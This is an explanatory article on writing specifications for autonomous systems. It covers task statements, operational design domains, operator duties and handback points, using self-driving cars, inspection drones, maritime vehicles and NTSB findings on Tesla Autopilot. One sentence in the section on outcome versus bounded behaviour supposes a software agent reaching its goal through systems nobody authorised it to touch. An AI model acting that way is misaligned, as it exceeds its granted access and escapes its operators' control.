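# How to specify an autonomous system: its task, its operating conditions, the operator's duties and the point at which it hands back control

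## What a specification of an autonomous system has to settle

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions towards a task without a person directing each one. Examples include a car that drives itself on the motorway, a drone that surveys a pipeline, an insulin pump that sets its own dose and a software agent that works through somebody's inbox. A specification describes what such a system should do. Engineers build from it, testers check the product against it, and investigators consult it after an accident. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) reports that industry still relies on carefully worded natural language and that mathematical specifications are largely confined to systems whose failure would be too damaging.

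Few autonomous systems work everywhere and all the time, and a person usually handles the situations they can't. A specification therefore has to settle the task, the conditions in which the system performs it, the duties of the operator (the person who supervises the system or stands by to take over), and the handback point (the stated condition at which the system must begin to return control to the operator). Road traffic has the most detailed vocabulary for these matters, but they also apply to other autonomous systems. NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008), a glossary for unmanned systems in general, has entries for mission, environment, operator and operator intervention.

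### From a hazard to a requirement

A motorway driving feature might steer, brake and keep the car's distance at up to 110 km/h once the driver switches it on, and the driver might then be allowed to read. The car could still run into fog, and weather is one of the limits on existing features of this kind. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that the German systems worked only in good weather, on approved motorways and, until recently, at no more than 60 km/h.

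A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in unfavourable surroundings. In fog, an obvious hazard is driving too fast to stop within the distance the car's sensors cover. Some invented but plausible figures show how this hazard leads to a requirement. Suppose the car needs half a second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². From a speed of v metres per second, it stops in 0.5v + v²/10 metres, or about 109 m at 110 km/h. If fog prevents the sensors from detecting a stationary car until it is 80 m away, the feature will brake as designed and still hit the stationary car at roughly 60 km/h. To stop within 80 m, the moving car would have to be travelling at no more than 93 km/h.

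So the engineer writes, "While engaged, the feature shall keep the car slow enough to stop within the distance at which its sensors can currently detect a stationary vehicle." This is a safety requirement, a testable statement of what the system must do or avoid to keep a named hazard acceptably unlikely. A tester can park a dummy car in artificial fog and check whether the feature meets the requirement.

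The calculation also contains an assumption, meaning something the specification relies on but the system cannot bring about. It assumes that the road offers enough grip to brake at 5 m/s². If there is ice, the software can do everything specified and the car will still crash. Sogokon and colleagues describe a common remedy, taken from Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia, which is to state the assumptions about the environment as part of a contract. The contract requires the system to behave as promised only while those assumptions hold. Once an assumption is written down, a colleague can ask how often it will be false, and whether the car could measure grip and slow down accordingly. If it could, part of the assumption becomes a requirement.

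A car that drives too fast into fog is dangerous even if nothing on it has broken. Sogokon and colleagues distinguish functional safety from nominal safety. Functional safety deals with hazards from hardware and software failures and is the subject of the car industry's standard ISO 26262. Nominal safety deals with whether the vehicle's decisions are safe when everything is working. An analysis of how each component might fail will not reveal the danger of a working car driving too fast into fog.

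### Taking the parts away one at a time

A first draft for the motorway feature might read like this:

- Task: keep the car in its lane and at a safe distance from other traffic on a motorway, at up to 110 km/h, until the driver takes over or the route leaves the motorway.
- Conditions: motorways with a central barrier, by day or night, while the sensors can detect a stationary car at 150 m or more.
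- Operator's duties: the driver may look away from the road, but must stay awake in the driver's seat and take over on request.
- Handback point: the feature starts asking the driver to take over when the detection distance falls below 150 m.

A specification has to state the operating conditions, because otherwise two competent engineers can make different assumptions about them. If the specification for a motorway driving feature leaves them out, the programmer may conclude that the car has to keep driving in fog, at walking pace if necessary, since fog is common on motorways. The tester may assume that fog was excluded and expect the car to ask the driver to take over. The car would then fail the test even though it behaves as the programmer intended.

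If the specification omits the task, engineers will disagree about what the feature may do in fog. Taking the next exit and waiting in a lay-by is sensible if the task is to get the occupant home safely, but not allowed if the task is to hold a lane on a motorway. If the specification omits the operator's duties, they will disagree about what the driver is doing. An engineer who assumes the driver is watching the road will think a chime and an immediate switch-off are enough, since the driver has seen the fog too, while one who assumes the driver is absorbed in a novel will think the same design lethal.

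The draft needs its handback line even though the conditions already contain the figure of 150 m, because a limit on where the system works does not fix what happens as the car approaches it. The feature might switch off at 149 m, ask the driver to take over while it is still within its limits, or slow to a crawl without ever asking. French law settles part of this. The traffic-code article reproduced in the French ecology ministry's *Vehicles and automated transport systems* (2022) obliges an automated system to request a takeover when its own state no longer lets it control the vehicle, when its conditions of use no longer hold, and when it anticipates that they probably will not hold for the rest of the manoeuvre. By that standard, the draft above has the car ask too late. A car that has received a fog warning for the next stretch of road would have to ask before it got there.

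The handback requirement can be written as what Sogokon and colleagues call a response pattern, □(P → ◇Q), which means that whenever P happens, Q eventually follows. Here P is reaching the limit and Q is the request to the driver. "Eventually" is too weak, since a request that arrives after the crash satisfies the formula. Logics with time bounds allow the stricter □(P → ◇[0,T] Q), which requires Q within T seconds. The specification's author then has to justify the choice of T and leave the driver enough time after it to take over.

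### The SAE vocabulary and its levels

Most writing about automated driving borrows its terms from J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), by the engineering association SAE International. The wording here comes from the technically equivalent ISO edition, iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*.

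The dynamic driving task, or driving task for short, covers steering, speed control, watching the surroundings, responding to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It excludes strategic choices such as the destination and waypoints, and so arguably excludes a decision to take the next exit to avoid fog. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the system is designed to work, such as weather, place, time of day and type of road. Fallback is the response to a relevant failure or to leaving the ODD. Either the user drives on or brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, or the system brings it there. A minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. A system may be able to perform the driving task but not the fallback, or the reverse.

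J3016 sorts features into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The distinctions between Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for a specification, and they depend on who must respond when the system reaches its limit.

| Level | Who performs the driving task | Who must respond at the limit | In the fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The system steers and controls speed; the driver does the rest and supervises | The driver, with or without a warning | The driver should have noticed the fog and may have to take over at once |
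| 3 | The system, all of it | A "fallback-ready user", after a request | The system issues a request and drives on for at least several seconds |
| 4 | The system, all of it | The system | The car brings itself to a minimal risk condition; the design may or may not let a person take over instead |

The table simplifies Level 3. A Level 3 feature may be able to stop by itself on a hard shoulder when there is one, but iTeh Standards' text states that this does not make it Level 4, because a Level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition whenever one is necessary. The levels apply to features, not to whole cars. One vehicle can offer a Level 2 feature in town and a Level 3 feature on the motorway, so the driver's duties depend on which feature is in use.

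Writing "Level 3" in a specification settles who has to respond, but not which conditions make up the ODD, when the request comes or how many seconds "several seconds" means. The level also doesn't describe what people actually do. J3016 defines a role by what the design expects of a person, so a driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver.

The 2021 edition of J3016 was still current in September 2026. *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (SAE International, 2021) lists a clearer distinction between Levels 3 and 4 first among that edition's changes. A successor is in preparation. iTeh Standards lists the ISO text as "to be revised", and the project page of the German standards body DIN, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, shows work on a new edition since August 2023. In April 2025, SAE International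 published a separate document for heavy vehicles, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Truck and Bus Automated Vehicle Systems* (2025), with its own levels. Anyone who cites a level in a contract or a safety case should also give the edition.

### Why the user manual is not enough

A carmaker could put all of this in the manual. An instruction such as "Do not use in dense fog" is clear enough and costs nothing, but it requires nothing of the company. The driver has to remember the instruction, notice the fog even while reading, and judge whether it is dense.

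A more specific requirement is that the feature shall recognise when its detection distance has dropped below 150 m and shall start the takeover request within one second. The perception team is responsible for meeting it, and a tester can check it on a foggy track. If somebody proposes two years later to relax 150 m to 100 m because customers dislike the interruptions, the requirement links to the hazard it came from, and the proposer has to account for the 109 m stopping distance.

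The French ecology ministry reached a related conclusion while working out how to describe an ODD. It decided against including every traffic hazard a system can manage, because drivers would then get control back unpredictably, depending on whether a given hazard was on the list. The ministry thought it very ambitious to expect drivers to learn such a list in enough detail, let alone one for each system they might drive. This is a reason not to state the system's limits only in a manual. The ministry also wants an ODD to be described in quantities that the system, or equipment supporting it, can measure and observe. The same document concedes that this is difficult in fog, because poor visibility weakens the perception the system would use to recognise its limit. The 150 m figure is only as reliable as the feature's estimate of its own detection distance, so that estimate needs a test too.

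The manual still has to state the operator's duties, since drivers cannot perform a duty they have never heard of. But for the system, "the driver stays awake" is an assumption, however firmly the manual is worded. The specification can instead require a check on that assumption, such as a camera that tracks the driver's eyes and a defined response when they close. The UN rule for driver assistance systems, R171, takes this approach at Level 2. S&P Global describes it as allowing hands-free motorway driving with constant monitoring of the driver.

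### What the driving licence covered

All this assumes that someone can write down what the system should do. Researchers in formal methods, the branch of computer science that specifies and verifies systems mathematically, are less sure. Sogokon and colleagues see "a degree of ambiguity" about what would count as a genuine specification for an autonomous system. One suggestion they report is that if a licensed driver or pilot could otherwise do the job, the machine should meet the same requirements that person must meet to get the licence.

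Applying the rules for human drivers to autonomous systems is appealing because society already accepts licensed drivers, but the licence relies on much that nobody wrote down. Drivers owe other people "reasonable care", and in a driving test the examiner interprets the rules and watches for breaches. Replacing "driver" with "autonomous system" throughout the Highway Code would leave the rules as vague as before, without an examiner to interpret them or watch for breaches.

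Researchers have tried two ways to close the gap. According to the survey, Webster and colleagues took three short passages from the roughly 15,000 words of the British Rules of the Air and translated them into temporal logic: turn right when meeting another aircraft head-on, make turns to the left near an aerodrome, and do not taxi without permission. They then checked a model of an unmanned aircraft against these rules. The translation is exact but covers only three rules, and the results of the check hold for the real aircraft only if the model is accurate. Researchers have so far been unable to translate rules that refer to what a pilot of a certain skill could manage. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a maker of driving systems, instead wrote their own definition of reasonable care as five rules, with safe distances given as formulas. Because the definition was precise, critics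 could see that they disagreed with it. They replied that the rules ensure the car is not to blame for an accident, which is a different aim from avoiding one.

Learned components add to the difficulty. A neural network that recognises pedestrians typically has no specification of its own. Seshia and colleagues, in work the survey also cites, propose deriving one from the specification of the whole system. This is reasonable, but it makes the system's specification even more important.

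The ambiguity affects some of the four parts more than others. Much of the task and many of the conditions can be adapted, with effort, from rules for people, but the handback point mostly cannot. A driver alone in fog slows down, pulls off the road or stops, because there is nobody to hand the car to. The driving test therefore doesn't cover handing over control, and rules written for human drivers contain no wording for it that a specification could borrow. Whoever writes the specification has to derive the handback point from the hazard, starting with calculations like the stopping distance above.

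## Writing the task statement

A pipeline company might give its inspection drone this task: "Inspect the pipeline from valve station A to valve station B and report any damage." An experienced pilot could work from that sentence, knowing roughly how close to fly, when to give up and whom to ring if something blocks the way. The drone's software has only what engineers put into it, so the task statement has to supply the rest:

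1. Goal: what should exist or be true when the work is over.
2. Permitted actions and resources: what the system may do, and how much time, energy and space it may use.
3. Forbidden actions: what it may not do even if the goal seems to need it.
4. Completion condition: the observable state in which it stops because it has finished.
5. Abort condition: the observable state in which it stops although it has not finished.
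6. Authority to change the task: who may alter the other lines while the system is running, and when a change takes effect.

An abort condition differs from a handback point. A drone that turns back because its battery is low has aborted its task without handing control to an operator.

### Outcome or bounded behaviour

"Inspect the pipeline" is an outcome statement, because it specifies a result but not how to achieve it. "Fly this route at 120 m above sea level and record" is a statement of bounded behaviour. It specifies what the system must do, and whoever drew the route is responsible for whether that produces the intended result.

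A tester can check the behaviour statement by laying the flight log over the planned route, but showing that the flight achieved anything is much harder. Suppose the pipe lies 100 m above sea level, so that the camera passes 20 m above it and each pixel covers 3 mm. Where the ground drops by 20 m, the distance doubles and each pixel covers 6 mm. The log still matches the route, but the pictures may be too coarse to show a crack. If a crane has gone up since the route was planned, the drone can hit it while doing exactly what the statement requires.

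Under the outcome statement, the drone can deal with the crane by flying round it, at least in theory. But to verify the outcome, a tester has to know what damage the drone should have found, which probably means planting defects on a test pipe and arguing that real ones look similar. The tester also has to consider every method the drone might choose. Similarly, a software agent given only a goal can reach it through systems that nobody authorised it to touch.

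NASA's *HR-39*, a requirement for crewed spacecraft, shows the same imbalance. In one sentence, it requires the spacecraft to be capable of autonomously operating every function whose loss would be catastrophic, but it prescribes no mechanism. The rationale is that communication could fail or the crew could be incapacitated. The accompanying advice on checking the requirement fills pages and covers simulations of normal and abnormal scenarios, full test coverage of safety-critical code and independent verification.

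Most task statements need both an outcome to define the goal and bounded behaviour to set the limits. Two published methods show how to turn a loosely defined task into statements like these.

### A seabed survey in Event-B

*Developing a Framework for Trustworthy Autonomous Maritime Systems* (Dghaym, Turnock and colleagues, 2019) concerns software that plans missions for several unmanned vehicles at once. In its example, underwater vehicles survey the seabed and a surface vessel recovers them while keeping in contact with an unmanned aircraft. The inputs were what the vehicles' owners and the client already knew: the goals, the vehicles' interfaces, limits on communication, known failures and existing safety rules.

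Under one safety rule, planning had to keep the vehicles apart because they could not avoid collisions by themselves. The engineers concluded that initial plans must account for the vehicles' positions and known obstacles, updated plans must reach the vehicles when conditions change, and each vehicle needs a timeout and a prepared plan in case it loses contact. From these conclusions they derived four requirements: the software must be able to assign vehicles to a mission, give them tasks, supply plans before the mission starts and modify plans during it.

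They then modelled the mission in Event-B, a mathematical notation that describes a system by its variables and the events that change them. An event can have a guard, a condition that must hold before it can happen. An invariant is a condition that must hold at all times, and the tools require a proof that every event preserves it.

The coarsest model had only three events: define the mission, start it, complete it. Even that raised questions the requirements had left open. Can the software run several missions at once? Must every vehicle be present at the start? When is a mission complete? The team settled on one mission at a time and added a fifth requirement, a minimum criterion for starting. In the next, more detailed model it became an invariant:

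missionStart = TRUE ⇒ requiresMin[missionTasks] ⊆ capabilities[assign⁻¹[missionTasks]]

Once a mission has started, the vehicles assigned to its tasks must together have at least the capabilities those tasks require. The proof of this condition fails if another event can remove a capability from a vehicle in use, so the team adds a guard that forbids the removal. The guard can stop a planner from reassigning a sonar but can't prevent the sonar from breaking. The team also noticed that if vehicles may leave their tasks during the mission, the condition can only be checked at the start. The specification then needs a separate abort condition that states what happens when a capability is lost partway through.

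A further level of detail introduced plans, each a series of locations. The mission could not count as successfully complete until the vehicles had covered them all. This condition describes the vehicles' behaviour, and a vehicle could meet it while making a useless recording. The team also found that nobody had decided whether a vehicle should switch to a new plan immediately or enter a safe state first.

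The follow-up, by Dghaym, Hoang and colleagues, in *An STPA-based Formal Composition Framework for Trustworthy Autonomous Maritime Systems*, added a hazard analysis based on STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), which looks for danger in the commands that pass between parts of a system. For each command, the analyst asks what happens if somebody issues it, fails to issue it, or issues it out of sequence or for the wrong duration. Applied to "generate plan", these questions gave three requirements:

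- A generated plan may run through a no-go zone, so the software shall not approve or send such a plan.
- Without a plan the vehicles cannot carry out the mission, so a mission shall start only with generated and validated plans.
- Planning while the operator is still defining goals can leave the system in an indeterminate state, so planning shall start only after the operator has confirmed all the goals.

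The output also includes a safety envelope, a boundary that the system's decisions must stay within. The paper describes only one such boundary in detail, the no-go zones. A separate program checks every plan against every zone before the plan goes out. The operator defines the mission, approves plans and can abort.

Tracing the causes of hazards exposed another gap, because an obstacle may appear too suddenly for an updated plan to arrive. The paper therefore proposes that a vehicle shall deviate from its plan to avoid danger and that the planning software shall be informed. But the vehicles had no collision avoidance to begin with, so somebody would have to fit it or a person would have to steer.

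The team wrote the planning software in Python from the models and tried it with a vehicle from each of the three domains. They translated the models by hand, so the proofs cover the models but not necessarily the program. STPA is also qualitative, so it can identify a dangerous command but can't estimate how often the danger will arise.

### A pilot's checklist as a specification

*Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* (Costello, 2020) starts from a job that people already do, landing a US Navy helicopter on unprepared ground. It draws on the pilots' SWEEP checklist (size and slope, wind, elevation, escape route, power), interviews with the senior officers who qualify helicopter commanders, and observation of junior pilots going through qualification.

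Costello turned the job into a sequence of states. The software checks the fuel, selects a landing zone, runs the SWEEP checks and plans an approach, then keeps checking as the helicopter flies to a hover and descends to the ground. The task is complete when the helicopter has landed safely. If a check fails during the approach, the helicopter flies its escape route and starts again. If fuel drops to the amount needed to reach a safe landing field, it flies there. A table of all the conditions confirmed that every combination leads to exactly one outcome, and a theorem prover checked the logic.

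The result is eight yes-or-no assessments, with example limits for an H-60 helicopter:

| Assessment | Limit |
|---|---|
| Size | a clear circle 75 ft across |
| Slope | at most 5° fore and aft, 2° sideways |
| Obstructions | none in the circle that would hinder a safe landing |
| Wind | 2 to 20 knots of headwind, under 5 knots of crosswind |
| Power | a 10% margin throughout the approach and landing |
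| Elevation | below 3,000 ft |
| Approach | a valid route to the hover point |
| Escape | a valid route back from anywhere on the approach |

Eight binary answers give 2⁸ = 256 combinations, and only one of them permits a landing. The software may land at any spot that passes, so nobody needs to predict where on an empty football field it will land. Four commanders with authority to qualify pilots agreed that the assessments would be sufficient, provided the underlying assumptions held. One of these assumptions, behind the "obstructions" line, is that the software can tell a threatening object from a harmless one.

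Flight records from another aircraft, a UH-1 helicopter that Aurora Flight Sciences had equipped to land autonomously, suggest how much can go wrong there. Aurora did this work under a separate research contract, so the flights did not test Costello's eight assessments directly, but the task was the same and several of the checks were similar. Costello judged the records as a navy test team would. In six flights under controlled conditions, the helicopter made 33 autonomous landings and met the contract's landing requirements. It made another 46 in 15 flights at a Marine base in the California desert, and Costello found it unsuitable in those conditions.

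The software treated any object 11 inches high as an obstacle, so it rejected sites with shrubs and tumbleweed that the rotor wash would have blown away. On one flight, the safety pilot had to land by hand to deliver water as a result. On another, Marines had laid out sandbags to show the pilot where to land, and the software avoided them as obstacles. It also stopped searching once it found an acceptable site, even if a better one was close by.

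According to Costello, none of these landing decisions was unsafe, although the safety pilot twice took over elsewhere in the flights to keep the helicopter out of trees. The helicopter stayed within its landing limits but still failed at parts of the job. An obstacle matters because it can tip over or damage the helicopter, and height is only an indirect measure of that danger. The limits also did not distinguish between acceptable sites. Costello recommends adding a cost function, a formula that ranks the options, so that the software keeps looking for a better site.

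This is a good reason to write the goal and the safety limits as separate lines and test both. The tutorial *Engineering safe robotics software from simulation models via RoboSim* gives a firefighting drone one set of requirements for the mission and another for safety.

### Rewriting the drone's task

The table below expands the pipeline company's sentence, using invented figures. It omits limits on wind and visibility, which belong in the operating conditions. The line about starting addresses the gap that the Event-B model exposed.

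| Part | New line | Hazard it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Photograph the whole pipe from A to B at 3 mm per pixel or finer, and mark suspected cracks, dents and leaks | Coarse pictures pass for an inspection and a leak goes unrepaired |
| Start | Take off only with a checked route, a working camera and enough charge for the route and the return | The drone sets off on a flight it cannot finish |
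| Permitted | Choose any path and speed within 40 m of the pipe on either side and below 60 m above the ground, using one battery charge | The drone strays into other aircraft's airspace |
| Forbidden | Do not enter a mapped no-go zone or come within 30 m of a person | The drone hits a power line or a bystander |
| Completion | Stop when every metre of pipe has a usable picture or appears on a list of gaps, and the drone has landed at its base | The drone circles a hidden stretch until its battery is empty, or the operator believes somebody has inspected it |
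| Abort | Fly home when the remaining flight time equals the time needed to get home in the present wind plus three minutes | The drone comes down on a road or a house |
| Changes | Accept changes only from the named operator, and only after the new route has passed the same checks as the first | An intruder diverts the drone, or a hurried correction sends it through a no-go zone |

The abort line accounts for distance and wind because a fixed battery percentage doesn't control the hazard. If the line simply said "return at 25% battery", as many people would write it, a drone with 40 minutes of flight time would have 10 minutes to get home. At an airspeed of 10 m/s in still air, it covers 6 km in that time, just enough to return from the far end of a 6 km pipeline. Against a 4 m/s headwind, it covers 3.6 km and comes down 2.4 km short. A fixed percentage is easier to test, since testing the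 full abort line means varying both distance and wind and also checking the drone's estimate of the wind.

The line about changes needs care when several drones are in the air. *Formal Development of Policing Functions for Intelligent Systems* (Bogdiukiewicz, Butler and colleagues, 2017) describes a ground station whose operators can redirect drones in flight. A new route takes time to arrive, and until the drone confirms it, the drone could be flying either the old route or the new one. The paper's checker therefore requires both routes to be clear of the routes of all other drones. The paper doesn't consider communication failures, so a specification that borrows this rule must also cover the case where the confirmation never arrives.

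### Does a list of permitted actions defeat the purpose?

An engineer might object that this defeats the purpose of buying an autonomous drone. If the company has to list every permitted action, it may as well program the route, and the drone will be unable to respond when it encounters the crane.

The objection is right about lists of steps, but the "permitted" line in the table contains none. It limits where the drone may go and how much energy it may use, and the drone can pass the crane on either side if there is room in the corridor. Bogdiukiewicz and colleagues also limit an effect, by requiring any two aircraft to stay at least a set distance apart at every moment, however the planner arrives at their routes. A separate program, the policing function, checks each proposed route against that rule, so the company can switch to a more capable planner without verifying the policing function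 again.

Aviation has moved some way towards this approach. Costello and Xu (2023) propose that the navy clear an aircraft to behave unpredictably inside a defined envelope. The standards body ASTM sets out in its practice F3269-21 how a manufacturer can provide evidence that a run-time assurance architecture keeps the flight behaviour of a drone with complex software acceptably safe. The manufacturer writes requirements for that architecture, puts them into the specification of the larger system and verifies them there. ASTM expects this to help with functions that have been hard to certify by traditional methods.

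A limit on effects works only if the system can measure the effect. It can measure its distance to another aircraft, but "do not alarm livestock" needs a stand-in such as a minimum height, which can fail as the 11-inch rule did with tumbleweed. A list of forbidden effects also leaves out any its author didn't foresee, whereas a list of permitted steps blocks every step its author didn't foresee, including harmless ones.

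Which mistake is worse depends on the action. For flying round a crane, limits on effects seem clearly better, since the possible harms are few and the drone can measure how close it is to causing them. But if the company later fits the drone with an arm that can close a valve, closing the wrong one could cut off a town's gas, and the drone can't measure that from the air. For that action, the task statement should name the valve, give the steps and require the operator's approval before the arm moves.

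## Writing the operating conditions, normal and degraded

The inspection drone has a task statement but still needs operating conditions. Road engineers have an international standard for writing such conditions, ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023). It provides a vocabulary for the operational design domain (ODD) and rules for combining the terms, but the manufacturer sets the limits.

### The hierarchy and the default

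ISO 34503 sorts conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery is everything that stays in one place, including road types, junctions, lane markings and signs. A traffic light counts as scenery because it doesn't move, even though it changes colour. Environmental conditions are weather, particles in the air, light and connectivity. Dynamic elements are other traffic and the vehicle itself, so a limit on the vehicle's speed belongs in this category.

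Each of these branches into finer attributes, and an ODD that includes an attribute also includes everything below it. Including "rainfall", for example, includes a cloudburst. If the system can handle only light rain, the author has to specify light rain and give a numerical limit, which is less than 2.5 mm/h in the standard's example. Likewise, an ODD that includes a port includes everything inside the port unless the text excludes it.

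The author also has to choose whether conditions the ODD doesn't mention are allowed (a permissive ODD) or forbidden (a restrictive ODD). *Implementation aspects of Distributed ODD attribute Value Awareness* (Vreeswijk, Khastgir and colleagues, 2023), a report for Europe's road authorities, gives an example of a permissive ODD that excludes all rain, heavy snow, mist, fog and roundabouts. That ODD doesn't mention wind or darkness, so the car may drive through a gale at night. It also forbids light rain while allowing light snow, which is easy to overlook in a list of exclusions.

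For a safety requirement, the restrictive default is usually the better choice because it makes omissions easier to catch. If an author forgets to specify wind, a car with a restrictive default won't drive even in a breeze, and testers will notice on the first day. With a permissive default, the car will drive in a storm, and the omission may go unnoticed until a storm occurs.

Neither default makes an ODD cover every possible condition. The industry association ASAM is developing OpenODD, a format that lets a computer read an ODD and check test scenarios against it. ASAM's concept document calls an ODD complete when every attribute in the chosen vocabulary falls either inside or outside the boundary. Either default achieves this for attributes the author didn't consider, but not for conditions the vocabulary can't describe. ASAM accepts that no vocabulary will cover everything.

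Some limits depend on each other. In one of ISO's examples, a system may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. Writing this as two separate limits, one on rain and one on speed, would either ban driving in rain or allow 70 km/h in the wet.

ISO 34503 also distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, the real conditions in the place where somebody wants to use the vehicle. For example, a city council could describe its streets and climate in a tender, and a manufacturer could reply with the ODD of its shuttle. The shuttle will need a response other than normal driving for any condition that is in the council's description but not in the ODD. For the motorway feature, these conditions would include at least fog, heavy rain and roadworks.

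### One entry in full

Suppose the motorway feature may drive only in light rain. ISO 34503 requires an objective measurement for each attribute, so the entry might read like the one below. The 2.5 mm/h figure comes from the standard's example, and the other figures are invented.

- Attribute: rainfall (environmental conditions, weather)
- Unit: millimetres per hour
- Limit: below 2.5
- Measurement: an optical sensor on the windscreen, accurate to within 0.4 mm/h
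- Action value: the feature responds when the sensor reads 2.1

The action value allows for the sensor's error, since a reading of 2.1 could mean the true figure is already 2.5. The requirement looks finished, because a tester could spray water on the car at a known rate and check that the feature responds.

On the road, though, the entry may fail. A shower might intensify evenly from nothing at its edge to 5 mm/h half a kilometre further in. A car entering it at 110 km/h meets 2.1 mm/h after 210 m and 2.5 mm/h after 250 m, which is 1.3 seconds later. If the driver needs ten seconds' notice, the car would have to respond 306 m before the limit, where the road is still dry. No action value on a windscreen sensor can give that much notice. The feature needs either information about the road ahead, perhaps from a weather radar service, or a lower speed whenever showers are nearby.

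### Detecting that a limit is near

For every entry, the system must therefore be able to detect that the limit is near while there is still time to act. A limit the system cannot sense cannot trigger a handback request, a lower speed or a stop. The ISO standard calls for the system to forecast an approaching boundary early enough to act, but excludes monitoring requirements from its scope. An ODD can follow the standard's format and still contain limits that no car can observe, so its author has to add a measurement and a warning time for each limit.

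Some limits of the operational design domain (ODD) are harder for the car to prepare for than others. Vreeswijk and colleagues sort departures from the ODD by whether the car can predict them and whether they happen at a fixed place. The end of the motorway is on the map, so the car can prepare for it kilometres ahead. Roadworks move, but the road operator knows where they are. A bank of dense fog can appear without notice, and the car may be unable to judge how thick it is before driving into it.

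For such cases, the report proposes that infrastructure supply what the car cannot measure. For example, a roadside weather station could send approaching vehicles the visibility inside the fog bank. In 2023, however, the report predicted that systems would rely entirely on their own sensors in the near term because the infrastructure wasn't ready, and manufacturers surveyed for it agreed. A specification that depends on roadside data has to state what the car does without it. The report treats missing information as a reason not to operate, which can be written as a testable requirement: "If the visibility report for the next 2 km is more than five minutes old, the feature shall treat that stretch as outside its ODD."

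A car that reacted to every momentary breach would be annoying and possibly dangerous, since it might brake hard for a single gust of spray. Vreeswijk and colleagues suggest adding a duration to such limits, and ISO 34503 mentions a boundary of "up to 2 min of heavy rainfall". But a car at 110 km/h covers 3.7 km in two minutes. The manufacturer can allow those two minutes only if it has shown that the car is safe in heavy rain for that long. If the car isn't safe, the timer only delays its response to an existing hazard.

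Some entries fail the test whatever the engineers do. A mobile data connection, for example, depends on masts and network traffic that the manufacturer does not control. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) considers an automated car that reaches roadworks outside its ODD and calls a remote driver to steer it through. If the connection drops halfway, the remote driver can no longer control the car, and the automated system is in conditions it was not designed for. The paper proposes allowing remote driving only where the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition by itself, using equipment built for that purpose.

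Under this proposal, the system doesn't need to predict a loss of connection, because the car is only allowed where losing the connection is tolerable. So far, the only support for the proposal is a worked use case. The same idea would help with other limits that can be reached without warning. If the motorway feature cannot detect black ice in advance, its author can restrict it to temperatures at which ice doesn't form. This rules out some days when driving would be safe, but a thermometer can show when the limit is approaching.

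According to *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation*, the ODD narrows the situations that a manufacturer has to show are safe, so the safety case is incomplete without a reason to believe that the system will stay within it. The paper offers four generic strategies for providing that reason.

### Autopilot outside its design conditions

A manufacturer can also publish a limit without enforcing it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined a fatal 2016 crash in Florida in which the driver was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, on a divided road with occasional intersections. According to Claims Journal's *NTSB Says Tesla Automation Contributed to 2016 Fatal Florida Crash* (2017), Tesla had warned owners not to use Autopilot on such roads, but the software still let them do so at up to 90 mph (145 km/h).

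The NTSB concluded that Autopilot's "operational design" had contributed to the crash. It also blamed the driver for inattention and overreliance on the automation. The NTSB found that the system had operated as designed (Fortune, 2017), so the problem was one of nominal safety, not a broken part.

The board recommended that manufacturers build in safeguards that restrict automated control to the conditions it was designed for. It also recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, develop a way to verify that Level 2 vehicles have these safeguards. The website autoevolution reproduces the wording.

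In March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot hit a truck crossing its path in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the car's driver. The car was travelling at 69 mph (111 km/h), and neither the driver nor Autopilot braked. Insurance Journal's *Tesla, Drivers, Regulators All to Blame for Fatal Crash, Says Safety Board* (2020) quotes the NTSB as saying this was the third fatal crash it had investigated that involved both over-reliance on Autopilot and the system's operational design. In its report on another fatal crash, in Mountain View, California, the NTSB listed risk assessment for the operational design domain (ODD) among the safety issues. It asked the regulator to determine whether the ability to use Autopilot outside its intended ODD posed an unreasonable risk (NHTSA, 2020).

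Tesla responded publicly in 2017 that Autopilot made driving considerably safer. It also changed the system after the Florida crash. According to ETSC's *US report urges better safeguards for automated cars following Tesla crash investigation*, the new version warned drivers sooner when they took their hands off the wheel, and the timing of the warnings varied with the type of road. Bloomberg's *Tesla criticized for not responding to accident investigators* (2021) quotes a March 2020 NTSB letter noting that five other manufacturers had replied to the recommendation but Tesla had not. IndustryWeek's *US officials slam Tesla over inaction on safety upgrades* reports that, four years after the recommendation, the NTSB's chair wrote to Elon Musk that she was "deeply concerned" by the company's inaction.

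The type of road is one of the easier limits to check, because a map shows it in advance. If Tesla's software could adjust its warnings to the road, it could probably also have refused to engage on some roads. Tesla's defenders could argue that a Level 2 driver has to supervise the car anyway, and so can be expected to choose suitable roads. But the investigations show that drivers ignored a written limit that the car did not enforce. They do not show how many crashes the software would have prevented by refusing to engage, because a driver who looks at a phone with Autopilot on might do the same with it off, and a handful of fatal crashes is too few to establish a crash rate.

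The corresponding requirement for the motorway feature is that it "shall engage only when the map and the camera both identify a motorway with a central barrier." Testers should then try to switch it on elsewhere. ISO 34503 calls for tests outside the operational design domain (ODD), inside it and across its boundary.

### Bad weather and broken parts

The specification should treat fog and a failing radar separately, even though both can shorten the distance at which a car detects an obstacle. Fog clears on its own, and a weather station or another car can report it, but a failed radar has to be replaced at a workshop, and only the car's self-checks will reveal the fault. ISO 34503 largely confines the ODD to the surroundings and puts "vehicle internal aspects" in an annex, so an author who fills in only the main headings can leave out faults entirely.

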